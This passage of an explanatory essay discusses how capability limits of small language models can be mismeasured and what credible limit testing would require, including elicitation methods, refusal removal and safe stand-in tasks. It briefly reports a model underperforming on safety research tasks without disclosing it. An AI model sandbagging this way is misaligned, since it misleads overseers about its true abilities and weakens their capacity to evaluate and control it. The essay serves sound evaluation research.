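A model may fail to recall a fact even if it hasn't reached its storage limit. It may have seen the fact too rarely in training, or learned it and then lost it. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that later facts can overwrite earlier ones.

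### How a measured limit could be wrong

Weak elicitation is probably the most common cause of a false limit. Even a well-trained model can score higher with a better procedure. Xu and colleagues had VibeThinker-3B solve each problem 32 times, pick out five key claims from each solution and try to refute them. They weighted each solution by the fraction of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with four surviving claims counted about a third as much as one with five. The final answer was the one whose solutions had the greatest total weight. This procedure raised the score on a set of olympiad-level problems from 76.4% to 80.6% without changing the model's parameters.

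Tests can also underestimate a model that performs below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. Refusals can have a similar effect, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may appear unable to carry them out. To avoid this, testers can train a copy of the model to stop refusing, as an attacker would.

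Better training can make a correct measurement outdated, as it did for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A limit measured on one model also may not apply to several working together. If a task requires five skills and a small model has room for only two or three, five models that each specialize in one skill could still do the task together. A 2-terabyte disk can hold nearly 150 models of 13.5 GB each, and the computer can load each one as needed. The models would have to pass their work to one another without losing important details, so testers should try teams of models as well as single ones.

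### What a credible limit would require

The testers would have to try at least as hard as a capable attacker. They would train models on the task, give them search and other tools, let them reason for days if necessary, and allow many attempts. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate fails all 100 about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes, and could find them if the results could be checked automatically.

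The same methods should also work on a larger model. If they produce the ability in a model with a trillion parameters but not in one with 30 billion, size is a plausible explanation for the difference. If they produce it in neither, the methods may be inadequate.

The tests need safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, because nobody should train a model to make a real weapon to find out whether it can. These could include software flaws that developers have already fixed, networks cut off from the outside world, and laboratory work with harmless microbes. A stand-in should be no harder than the real task, so that a model that fails it would probably fail the real task too.

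The testers would also need models from several developers. In *DiffCoT* (2026), two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama3-8B and Ministral3-8B, solved no AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. The researchers couldn't train them with their method, which needs some correct answers to learn from. Qwen3-4B, with half the parameters, could solve a few, and the same method raised its score on the 2025 problems from 5.5% to 30.0%. VibeThinker-3B, which is smaller still, has since scored 91.4% on the 2025 problems. Someone who had tested only the two larger models might have concluded that 8 billion parameters were too few to solve these problems.

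Any limit should expire on a set date unless someone repeats the tests. A safety margin in model size could make it last longer. If the number of parameters needed for a given score keeps halving every 3.5 months, it will fall about elevenfold in a year. To rule out an ability in 27-billion-parameter models until December 2027, testers would therefore have to find in December 2026 that models with about 290 billion parameters lack it. The trend comes from exam scores and may not hold for a dangerous skill, so a major advance in training should trigger new tests even if the limit hasn't expired.
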